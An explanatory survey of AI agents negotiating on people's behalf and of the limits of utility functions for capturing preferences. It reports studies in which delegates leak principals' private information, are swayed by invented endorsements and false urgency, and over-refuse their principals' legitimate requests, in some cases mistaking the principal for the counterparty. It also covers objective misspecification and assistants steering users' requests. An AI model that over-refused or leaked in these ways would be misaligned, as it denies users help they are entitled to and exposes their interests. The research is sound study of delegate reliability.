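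A delegate usually learns about its principal through an interview, which a person or program turns into a written brief. The delegate then interprets the brief and negotiates. Suppose Ana needs a hotel and would pay up to 120 euros for a quiet room, but only 90 for a noisy one. Her preferences can get lost in the interview, the brief, the delegate's interpretation of it, or the negotiation.

| Link | What can go missing | Example |
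|---|---|---|
| Interview | Preferences that nobody asks about and she doesn't mention | Ana forgets to say that noise bothers her |
| Brief | Reasons, exceptions and strength of feeling | "120 if it's quiet, 90 if not" becomes "budget: 120" |
| Delegate | The intended meaning of a vague brief | The delegate treats 120 as a price to aim for, not a limit |
| Negotiation | Her priorities, under pressure from the other side | The hotel's agent says rooms are running out, and the delegate takes a noisy one |

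Information lost at one link is also missing at the next. If the brief gives only a budget of 120 euros, even a delegate that negotiates brilliantly may accept a noisy room for 95 euros and count it as a success. The delegate could check with Ana before accepting, but this would use some of the time she hoped to save. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe the choice to use an agent as a trade-off between decision quality and effort.

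### Project Deal

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees of the AI company used its Claude models as delegates to buy and sell their belongings for a week in December 2025. Each participant took less than ten minutes to tell Claude what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how their delegate should behave. Their answers shaped the delegate's system prompt, the instructions a language model receives before it starts work. Each delegate had $100 to spend and posted listings, haggled and closed deals in a chat channel. The delegates could not consult the people they represented, and Anthropic says it does not think agents should work this way in practice.

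Four copies of the market ran in parallel. In two of them, every delegate used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants exchanged the goods their delegates had agreed on. That market produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

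People got better terms when the stronger model, Opus 4.5, represented them. In the mixed markets, they completed about two more deals than when Haiku 4.5 represented them. For the same item, an Opus 4.5 seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku 4.5 seller, and an Opus 4.5 buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku 4.5 buyer. These gaps are sizeable because the median price was only $12. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus 4.5 acted for the seller and $38 when Haiku 4.5 did. A higher price only moves money from the buyer to the seller, so the price gaps don't show that stronger agents made the market as a whole more valuable.

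Participants' ratings did not reflect the gap. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), deals by Opus 4.5 averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.5 averaged 4.06. These averages can hide complaints, because a deal that seems unfair to the buyer cancels out one that seems unfair to the seller. But people were also about equally satisfied with their deals, whichever model represented them.

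Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, suggests that people could see the deal they got but not the one they might have got. This plausibly explains the ratings of individual deals, but it doesn't fit another part of the survey, in which participants saw their results from all four markets and ranked them without knowing which model had produced which. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each mixed market, 17 preferred the Opus 4.5 result and 11 the Haiku 4.5 result. The items differed between markets, and getting the right items may have mattered more to people than a few dollars. The sample is also small. If we treat these 28 people as a random sample, the share of people who prefer the stronger model's result could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

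Instructions about how to negotiate made little difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for asking price, the difference was about $1 and not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay less. Participants chose their own instructions, so these comparisons could also reflect other differences between people who like to haggle and people who don't.

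One AI agent bought the person it represented a snowboard identical to one they already owned. The purchase matched the person's taste very closely, but they probably had little use for a second board.

### Project Swap

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) was a more controlled experiment. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their delegates then traded the books on an open trading floor, so that everyone could take home a book they would enjoy.

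Each participant also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the one their delegate produced from the conversation. The two rankings agreed on which book ranked higher in 61% of the 45 possible pairs, whereas guessing would produce 50% agreement. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but in the other 39% of pairs the delegate favoured the book its participant had ranked lower.

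The delegates traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about their principals. Suppose Ana and Ben would both be happier if they swapped books, and each delegate has an independent 61% chance of being right about which book its principal prefers. Both delegates will favour the swap only 37% of the time. If Ana and Ben would both rather keep their own books, the delegates will still swap them 15% of the time. Better bargaining would change neither figure, but if each delegate were right 80% of the time, they would make 64% of the good swaps and only 4% of the bad ones.

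The delegates could also ask Ana and Ben about a proposed swap before agreeing to it. This would prevent the bad swaps, but they would still miss good ones that neither delegate proposed.

Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This is stronger evidence than the comparison in Project Deal, because the experimenters varied the instructions themselves. Instructions did matter in work by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, cited by Baronchelli, in which small changes to the wording of pricing agents' instructions changed how far prices rose above competitive levels. Telling a delegate how to bargain is also different from telling it what the person wants, and Project Swap suggests that more information about what people wanted would have helped.

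### What the other side can learn

The other side in a negotiation can draw conclusions about a person from how their delegate behaves. Suppose a hotel's agent will quote Ana's delegate one final price for a quiet room that would otherwise stay empty. The agent assigns equal probability to 90, 120 and 150 euros as the most Ana will pay, and it aims to maximise the hotel's expected income.

| What the hotel's agent thinks her limit could be | Income from quoting 90 | Income from quoting 120 | Income from quoting 150 |
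|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 120 or 150 | **90** | 80 | 50 |
| 120 or 150 | 90 | **120** | 75 |
| 120 | 90 | **120** | 0 |

Ana's limit is 120. She pays 90 if her delegate reveals nothing and 120 if it reveals her limit. She also pays 120 if the delegate only hints that she "could go a bit above 90", because this rules out the lowest limit.

A delegate can also give away information by staying silent. If delegates always say so when their principal's limit is 90, the hotel's agent can infer from silence that the limit is higher. Ana's delegate keeps her limit private only if it would respond the same way whatever the limit was.

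### Leaking and over-refusing

Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, test whether delegates protect their principals in conversations like this. Li works for Pine AI, which sells an agent that negotiates bills and handles customer-service disputes by phone, so the company has a commercial interest in the subject. Their benchmark, PrincipalBench, has 75 test cases covering six kinds of failure:

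- stating a private fact, such as the lowest price a seller would accept;
- giving up the principal's position under pressure;
- hinting that the principal is eager or in a hurry;
- putting private information into a document, such as an advertisement;
- revealing confidential information about a third party;
- refusing the principal's own legitimate requests.

The last kind prevents a delegate from getting a perfect score by refusing everything. Li and Shi tested 13 models, 12 of which fell into two groups. Nine usually protected private information while still following their principals' requests. The other three, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-27B, rarely leaked anything but refused much of what they should have done. The table shows how often each group failed on the 36 core cases and on 24 cases written later.

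| | Nine selective models | Three over-refusing models |
|---|---|---|
| Refused a legitimate request, core cases | 14% | 67% |
| Leaked information, core cases | 12% | 3% |
| Refused a legitimate request, later cases | 9% | 82% |
| Leaked information, later cases | 18% | 1% |

The core cases come from a set that deliberately includes many cooperative requests, so a model that often refuses will have a high overall failure rate on them. The later cases have a more even mix, and the two groups still differed widely on them. Newer models have since been released, and these results may not hold for them.

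Li and Shi then wrote seven rules for delegates. For example, a delegate should treat the other party as a stranger whose claims it cannot verify, and should decline questions without describing what it is withholding. The rules had no significant effect on the selective models as a group and made the over-refusing ones worse. They also caused some delegates to mistake their own principal for the other party. In one set of 12 tests, a delegate refused its principal's requests nine times. Labelling each message with its sender reduced this to three.

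Training smaller models to follow the rules brought similar trade-offs, usually reducing leaks but increasing refusals, or the reverse. Li and Shi conclude that this is a structural limit. They also cite Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.8, which became more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating after the company removed some training in business skills and resistance to adversarial agents. That trade-off involves different qualities, so it supports their conclusion only loosely. Li and Shi tried five ways round the limit, but mostly with small models and a few hundred training examples at most, so their results can't show that no method would work. Language models also played all the other parties, and people may be harder to resist.

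### Training delegates to be loyal

*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the trade-off is not fixed. It defines loyalty as control over information in both directions. A loyal delegate keeps the other side from working out exploitable facts and doesn't let the other side's misleading claims change its own decisions.

To measure leakage, they give a delegate's reply to a second language model that has not seen the principal's private information, and ask it to infer as much as it can. This catches hints as well as direct statements. A judge then scores how much of each private fact the second model recovered, from 0 to 1. Leakage is the weighted average

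L = Σ wᵢsᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ,

where sᵢ is the score for fact i and wᵢ is 1, 2 or 3 depending on how harmful the disclosure would be. Suppose Ana's price limit has weight 3, her fixed travel dates have weight 2 and her employer's name has weight 1. If the second model recovers the limit completely, two thirds of the information about the dates and nothing about the employer, L is (3 + 1.34 + 0) ÷ 6, or 0.72.

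During training, the delegate's reward is U − 0.5L, where U measures progress on the task and L measures leakage of private information, both from 0 to 1. A reply that completes the task and leaks everything scores 0.5, while one that leaks nothing but makes a third of the progress scores 0.33. The factor of 0.5 determines how much privacy the delegate learns to give up for progress on the task, and different principals might want different factors.

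Strong models also failed before training. GPT-5.5 revealed a user's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental. When giving financial advice, it changed its recommendations in response to invented endorsements and false urgency, although it knew how much cash the user needed to have available. Being misled in this way can harm Ana even if her delegate reveals nothing, because the deal then reflects what the other side wanted the delegate to believe.

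Training reduced leakage by 31 to 44 percentage points in models with 8 billion parameters and improved their progress on tasks by up to 11 points. When the evidence included manipulated material, the trained models' decisions were up to 29 points more accurate. Training can therefore reduce leakage and increase usefulness together, at least in models that start out doing badly at both. Li and Shi's trade-off concerns refusals of the principal's own requests, so these results do not refute it. Huang and colleagues measured the fall in leakage in single exchanges, and the model that played the other side in training did not learn, whereas a real counterparty could keep probing and change its approach.

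### Would it help if everyone knew more?

A delegate that hides Ana's limit protects her, but secrecy can also keep the two sides from finding a trade that benefits both, because neither knows what the other values. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, distinguish between discovering value (finding such trades) and capturing it (getting a larger share). The same information can help with both.

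They tested ten language models in three kinds of market, with copies of the same model acting for all sides. Every delegate knew its own principal's values exactly and had instructions to maximise its own gains. The experimenters varied what the delegates knew about the others:

- In trade, two delegates exchanged goods. With coarse information, each knew how the other ranked the goods. With full information, it knew the exact value of each.
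- In bargaining, a buyer and a seller negotiated one price. With coarse information, they knew whether any price would benefit both. With full information, each knew the other's limit.
- In auctions, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price. With coarse information, they knew the order of the buyers' values and of the sellers' costs. With full information, they knew all the figures.

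The table shows some of the results. Trade and auction scores are percentages of the largest possible total gain. The bargaining score is 1 if the two sides split the gain equally, lower if the split is uneven, and 0 if they fail to agree.

| Market | Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
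| Bargaining | GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Bargaining | Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Full information often made delegates greedier. In trade, several models made more counteroffers that increased their own gain but reduced the total. The effect was worst in auctions, where nobody could revise a price. Suppose a room costs the hotel 60 euros to provide and is worth 120 to Ana. If each side knows only its own figure, the hotel might ask for 80 and Ana's delegate might bid 100, and they would trade at the midpoint, 90. If each side knows both figures, the hotel might ask for 110 and the delegate might bid 70, so they would make no deal and lose the 60 euros they could have gained between them.

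But full information helped Claude Sonnet 5 in trade, apparently because the model found better exchanges. No disclosure rule was best for every model, so a market designer could start by revealing enough for delegates to find good trades, then test whether more detail helps the models that will use the market.

In these experiments, each delegate's instructions contained its principal's exact values, so no information about preferences could be lost in an interview or a brief. Some markets still lost more than a third of their possible gains. In Project Swap, by contrast, the delegates traded well but had poor information about the people they represented. Knowing more about their own principals would have helped them, but knowing more about the other side can make an agreement less likely.

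### What counts as good representation?

The experiments use different measures, and a delegate can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose three delegates return with different rooms for Ana, who would still pay up to 120 euros for a quiet room and 90 for a noisy one.

| Room | Price | The kind she ranks first? | Her gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | **70** | No | 20 |
| Quiet | 90 | **Yes** | **30** |
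| Quiet | 110 | **Yes** | 10 |

A study comparing only prices would rank the first delegate highest, although the second served Ana better. Checking only the delegates' choices against her ranking would not distinguish the second from the third. If Ana saw only one of these deals, she might be satisfied with any of them, since each costs less than the room is worth to her.

Project Deal controlled for part of this problem by comparing prices for the same item. But money was not everyone's aim. One participant wanted colleagues to think of him as nice, not as a haggler, so a delegate that haggled a few more dollars out of them would have represented him badly. Huang and colleagues cite Liu (2026) on how succeeding in a negotiation can differ from serving the user.

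Rankings avoid the focus on money, but scoring them by agreement on pairs gives every mistake equal weight. If Ana will take home only one book, confusing her ninth and tenth choices usually does no harm, while confusing her first and second might. Her ranking is also only a prediction of what she will enjoy. Leakage is an even less direct measure of her interests, because a disclosure harms her only if someone uses it. All these measures leave out the effort a delegate saves her, which may be worth more to her than a slightly better price. In Project Deal, 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service.

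These measures also leave out people who are not part of the deal. Baronchelli cites a study by Laurito and colleagues in which AI assistants favoured products and papers described by language models more than human judges did. If delegates choose this way, people who write their own descriptions may lose out to people whose delegates write for them.

Project Deal had people rank parallel results, which comes closest to asking them which delegate served them best. They can weigh price, items and anything else they care about, and see what they could otherwise have had. But this method needs many more participants. If 61% of people really prefer the stronger model's result, as 17 of 28 did, a study would need about 170 participants for an 80% chance of detecting that preference.

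## Why is it hard to state what people want as a utility function?

Most of the methods described so far assume that Ana has a utility function and that the agent must find it. But she may leave something out when she states what she wants, her answers may depend on how the agent asks, and for some choices she may not have a complete ranking of the options.

### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

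Suppose Ana tells her agent to save money on her work trips and forgets to mention that she also needs rest. Let x be the money saved, in hundreds of euros, and y the change in her rest. The first savings barely reduce her rest, because the agent only has to pick slightly earlier trains, but further savings require night buses. Suppose y = −x²/4 and her utility is x + y.

| Money saved (x) | Rest (y) | Ana's utility |
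|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | **1** |
| 4 | −4 | 0 |
| 10 | −25 | −15 |
| 20 | −100 | −80 |

The agent's objective improves with every row, but Ana's utility peaks when x is 2 and then falls for as long as the agent can find further savings.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about objectives that omit something a person values. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The agent's objective includes only some of these attributes. As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the agent can always reduce it to gain more of an included one. So if the agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum.

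The person's utility eventually falls below any level we care to name if three conditions hold:

- For any level of utility, the achievable states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing any attribute far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad for the person.
- At least one ignored attribute can fall far enough.
- The agent pursues the same objective all the way.

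The first condition typically holds when each further gain in an attribute matters less or requires giving up more of something else. If each unit of savings always took away half a unit of Ana's rest, this condition would fail, and she would gain however far the agent went. If her rest could not fall below −3, the second condition would fail. The agent would stop at about x = 3.5, and she would still be better off than at the start. Real losses usually have some floor, unlike the "without limit" losses in the model, but they can be disastrous long before they reach it.

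Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The agent could keep the ignored attributes as they are, or the person could revise the objective as things change. For example, Ana could let the agent save until x is 2 and then tell it to stop. Regular revisions provably help if the agent changes things slowly, wastes no resources, and always has an objective that names the attributes that matter most at that point. Combining the two remedies in the right way leads to the best achievable state. However, the agent can only protect attributes it can detect, and Ana has to notice a loss before she can correct it.

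### Treating a written objective as evidence

The agent could also take Ana's instruction less literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward function as evidence about the true one. They assume that a designer tests a reward in certain situations and tends to choose one that works well there:

Pr(written reward | θ) ∝ exp(β × expected value, under θ, of the behaviour it produces in those situations).

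Bayes' rule then turns the written reward into a belief about θ. In the main example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The designer never considers lava, but the robot later encounters some. The test maps contained no lava, so a reward that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour on them as one that doesn't. The written reward is therefore no evidence that lava is safe.

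Suppose Ana told her agent to book the cheapest option, and all the options at the time ran by day. Now a night bus appears that is 20 euros cheaper than the train. The agent thinks there is an 80% chance that she doesn't mind travelling at night and a 20% chance that she would pay 60 euros to avoid it. Her earlier instruction fits both possibilities equally well.

| How the agent decides | What it does | Expected gain over the train |
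|---|---|---|
| Follows the instruction literally | Books the bus | 8 euros |
| Maximises expected utility | Books the bus | 8 euros |
| Prepares for the worst plausible θ | Books the train | 0 |
| Asks first | Books whichever she prefers | 16 euros, less the cost of asking |

An agent that maximises expected reward plans for the average of the reward functions it considers plausible, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot plan for the worst of a sample of them instead. In simulations, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. It could avoid lava even without a lava detector, because lava produced unfamiliar sensor readings and the robot could not rule out a penalty for them.

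The same caution would make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest asking the designer further questions. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward.

### When the question changes the answer

Inverse reward design still assumes that there is a fixed θ behind what people write. Psychologists have found that people often work out their preferences while answering, and that different questions lead them to different results. The best-known evidence comes from experiments with pairs of bets. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, describes one pair from a study in a Las Vegas casino:

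| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12 to win 12 chips | 1/12 to lose 24 chips | 9 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12 to win 79 chips | 10/12 to lose 5 chips | 9 chips |

People chose the safer bet and the long shot about equally often. When they named the lowest price at which they would sell each one, about 88% asked more for the long shot. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot, a pattern called preference reversal.

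*Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) attributes these reversals to differences between how people price bets and how they choose between them. Someone setting a price starts from the amount they could win and doesn't adjust it down far enough for the risk. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and focuses more on the chances of winning.

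In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safer bet. Reversals also occurred in an experiment with 14 participants, who received real payments and careful training. The experimenters interviewed 11 of them and pointed out the inconsistency. Six changed their answers after a little persuasion, three changed only after seeing how a trader could use their answers to take their money repeatedly, and two refused to change.

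Reversals also occur without gambling. Slovic describes a choice between two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. Of the people who chose directly, 67% picked that programme. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied the same choice. Ana's agent could get conflicting answers in the same way if it asked her both to choose between trips and to say how much speed she would give up for a lower price.

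### Are the answers just noisy?

Random mistakes around a fixed θ don't explain these results. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which each person truly preferred one bet but sometimes reported the opposite, with separate error rates for choices and prices. In the first experiment, people chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of cases, and made the opposite reversal in only 3.1%. No error rates in the model could produce the full pattern of answers.

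Asking more questions of both kinds doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Ana's choices suggest that w is 0.7, while her answers to trade-off questions suggest 0.5. An agent that treats both as measurements of the same w, each with a random error of about 0.1, will estimate w as 0.60 after 100 answers of each kind. It will calculate a standard error of about 0.01, even though neither set of answers supports that estimate. The agent would have booked the train if it had asked mostly trade-off questions, and the bus if it had asked mostly for choices.

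*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found a similar problem in training data for language models, where systematic errors did far more damage than random errors at the same rate. The agent could add a separate bias for each kind of question, but would then have to decide which kind to trust. Her answers alone can't settle this, just as her behaviour alone can't separate her preferences from her mistakes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some of the variation may be reasonable, because different situations call for different considerations.

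People may still have stable preferences despite this evidence. In a study that Slovic describes, only 10% of preference reversals involved circular choices, which violate transitivity. The other 90% arose because choosing and pricing gave different results. In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2015) inferred the value of each bet from repeated choices instead of asking for a price. With this method, reversals were few and small, although the same people showed strong reversals when asked for prices directly.

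A model with a fixed θ and random errors may therefore work well if the agent sticks to one kind of question. The safest kind is probably the one closest to the decision the agent has to make, which for Ana means choices between real trips. Reversals also disappeared in some markets where people made repeated decisions, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. A frequent traveller gets some of this practice, but someone choosing a career or a medical treatment usually doesn't.

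### Options that a person cannot rank

People may be unable to rank all their options, even after careful thought. Suppose Ana has two job offers, one in Lyon with more interesting work and one near her parents. She doesn't prefer either job to the other. The Lyon firm then offers another 500 euros a year. She prefers the new offer to the firm's first one, but still doesn't prefer it to the job near her parents.

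If the original jobs had been equally good to Ana, the extra 500 euros would have made her prefer the job that offered it. Since it didn't, she neither preferred one of the original jobs nor was indifferent between them. This is the small-improvement argument, which the philosopher Ruth Chang has developed. It challenges the completeness axiom of the utility theorem, because a utility function would have to give the original jobs either equal or different numbers. Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning that we can compare them even though neither is better and they are not equal. Another reply is that one job is better, or they are equal, and Ana can't tell.

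Isaiah Berlin's pluralism gives a reason to expect such cases. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) summarises it as the view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, so some conflicts between them have no correct weighting. If this leaves some options unranked, it also challenges completeness. But a person can rank options without a common measure by giving one value absolute priority. Someone who would refuse even a tiny chance of a fatal crash in return for a cheaper ticket has a complete ranking but violates continuity.

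*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) challenges the broader idea that AI systems should satisfy preferences at all.

Some researchers argue that preferences are not basic, because people form them from reasons and from values such as honesty or health. A ranking of options leaves those reasons out, so it gives little guidance about new situations. These researchers also cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete, and conclude that a utility function is at best an approximation.

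A common defence of completeness is that someone with incomplete preferences can lose money. Ana might swap the improved Lyon offer for the job near her parents, then swap that for the original Lyon offer. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up 500 euros a year worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that she can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already turned down.

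### Can uncertainty stand in for a missing utility function?

Spizzirri combines pluralism with two other problems. Facts about what people choose don't settle what an AI system ought to do, and any fixed description of values will stop fitting as AI systems change the world. For instance, a user's approval means less if an assistant has cultivated the trust behind it. Spizzirri argues that fixes for each problem make the others harder to solve, but acknowledges that this doesn't prove every fixed specification must fail.

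One of Spizzirri's objections applies directly to assistance games. An assistant can be unsure which utility function a person has, but this is different from being unsure whether the person has one. Ana's job offers provide a test. Suppose the agent considers two utility functions equally likely:

| Offer | First function | Second function | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Lyon with 500 euros more | 10.1 | 0.1 | **5.1** |
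| Near her parents | 0 | 10 | 5 |

An agent that maximises expected utility recommends the improved Lyon offer, and would do so even if the improvement were a single euro. Ana doesn't have that preference. The agent also calculates that learning her "true" utility function would be worth almost 5, so it has a strong reason to press her for an answer. If she makes one up, the agent will treat it as something that was already true of her.

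The objection is therefore correct about the standard assistance game, where every possible θ ranks all outcomes and the assistant averages over them. But the averaging causes the problem, and the same two utility functions can represent Ana's preferences if the assistant ranks one offer above another only when both functions do. Both rank the improved Lyon offer above the original, but they differ on how either compares with the job near her parents.

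An agent could also look for evidence that a ranking is missing. Suppose that, in a series of similar choices, Ana picks an improved option over the original 95% of the time, and picks the original over some alternative half the time. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that she will pick the improved option over the alternative 95% of the time. If she still picks each half the time, no fixed set of scores fits her choices. A model that draws a new θ for each choice could fit them, but then the agent would have no fixed θ to learn.

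Most training data can't show when a person finds two options incomparable, because people have to pick one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that forcing a choice can make a fully rational person look error-prone. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), people can answer that two options are incomparable, and the method learns a reward with several dimensions instead of one. However, people may also give that answer because the question was unclear.

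### What a planner could do instead

The simplest reply is to keep the utility function as an approximation and limit where the planner uses it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this for narrow tasks such as travel planning, where people usually know how to weigh time against comfort. They also note that a utility function is compact, while a long list of comparisons would give little guidance about new choices. Ana's agent could keep its formula for booking trips, but it shouldn't use the same w to advise her on which job to take. It would also need a way to recognise requests outside its task.

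An agent could instead keep a set of utility functions and discard only the options that are worse than some alternative under all of them. Suppose the set contains every w from 0.5 to 0.8. The plane is then always worse than the train, but neither the bus nor the train always beats the other, so the agent shows Ana both. When it plans over several steps, it also has to remember which options it has turned down, so that it doesn't end up with something worse than one of them.

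Spizzirri objects that an agent must eventually act, and that it can only choose among the remaining options by using a hidden weighting, choosing arbitrarily or asking a person. This is partly right. If Ana can't answer, minimax regret picks the bus, which is at most 0.1 worse than the best option, while the train could be 0.2 worse. But that calculation compares losses under different utility functions, so it depends on how the modeller scaled them. An arbitrary choice avoids the comparison and does no harm if Ana really has no preference. Asking her is easy for one trip, but asking people would be impractical for a system that moderates millions of posts.

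Incomplete preferences might also make an assistant safer. An assistant that adds up its reward across tasks can gain by persuading Ana to make easier requests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest an assistant that ranks plans only when they involve the same tasks at the same times, so that it has no preference about which tasks she sets. They say it is still unclear how to build such an assistant at scale.

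For general-purpose assistants, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mainly propose replacing preference satisfaction with the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant would admit what it doesn't know, help with hard choices without pretending that one option is best, and refuse to harm others. Ana's preferences would still guide its bookings, but within rules she couldn't always override. A planner could treat some rules, such as never hiding a relevant option, as constraints, but others, such as respecting her values, require judgment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that language models already learn something similar when raters judge whether responses are helpful or harmless, instead of saying what they want.

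Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the stakeholders to negotiate the standards for the assistant, so the stakeholders must settle disagreements that a utility function would have settled with weights. Spizzirri notes that telling a model to be helpful and harmless states the conflict between the two without resolving it. A list of standards can also leave out something important, just as Ana's instruction to save money left out her need for rest, so people need to be able to revise the list once they see what the assistant does.
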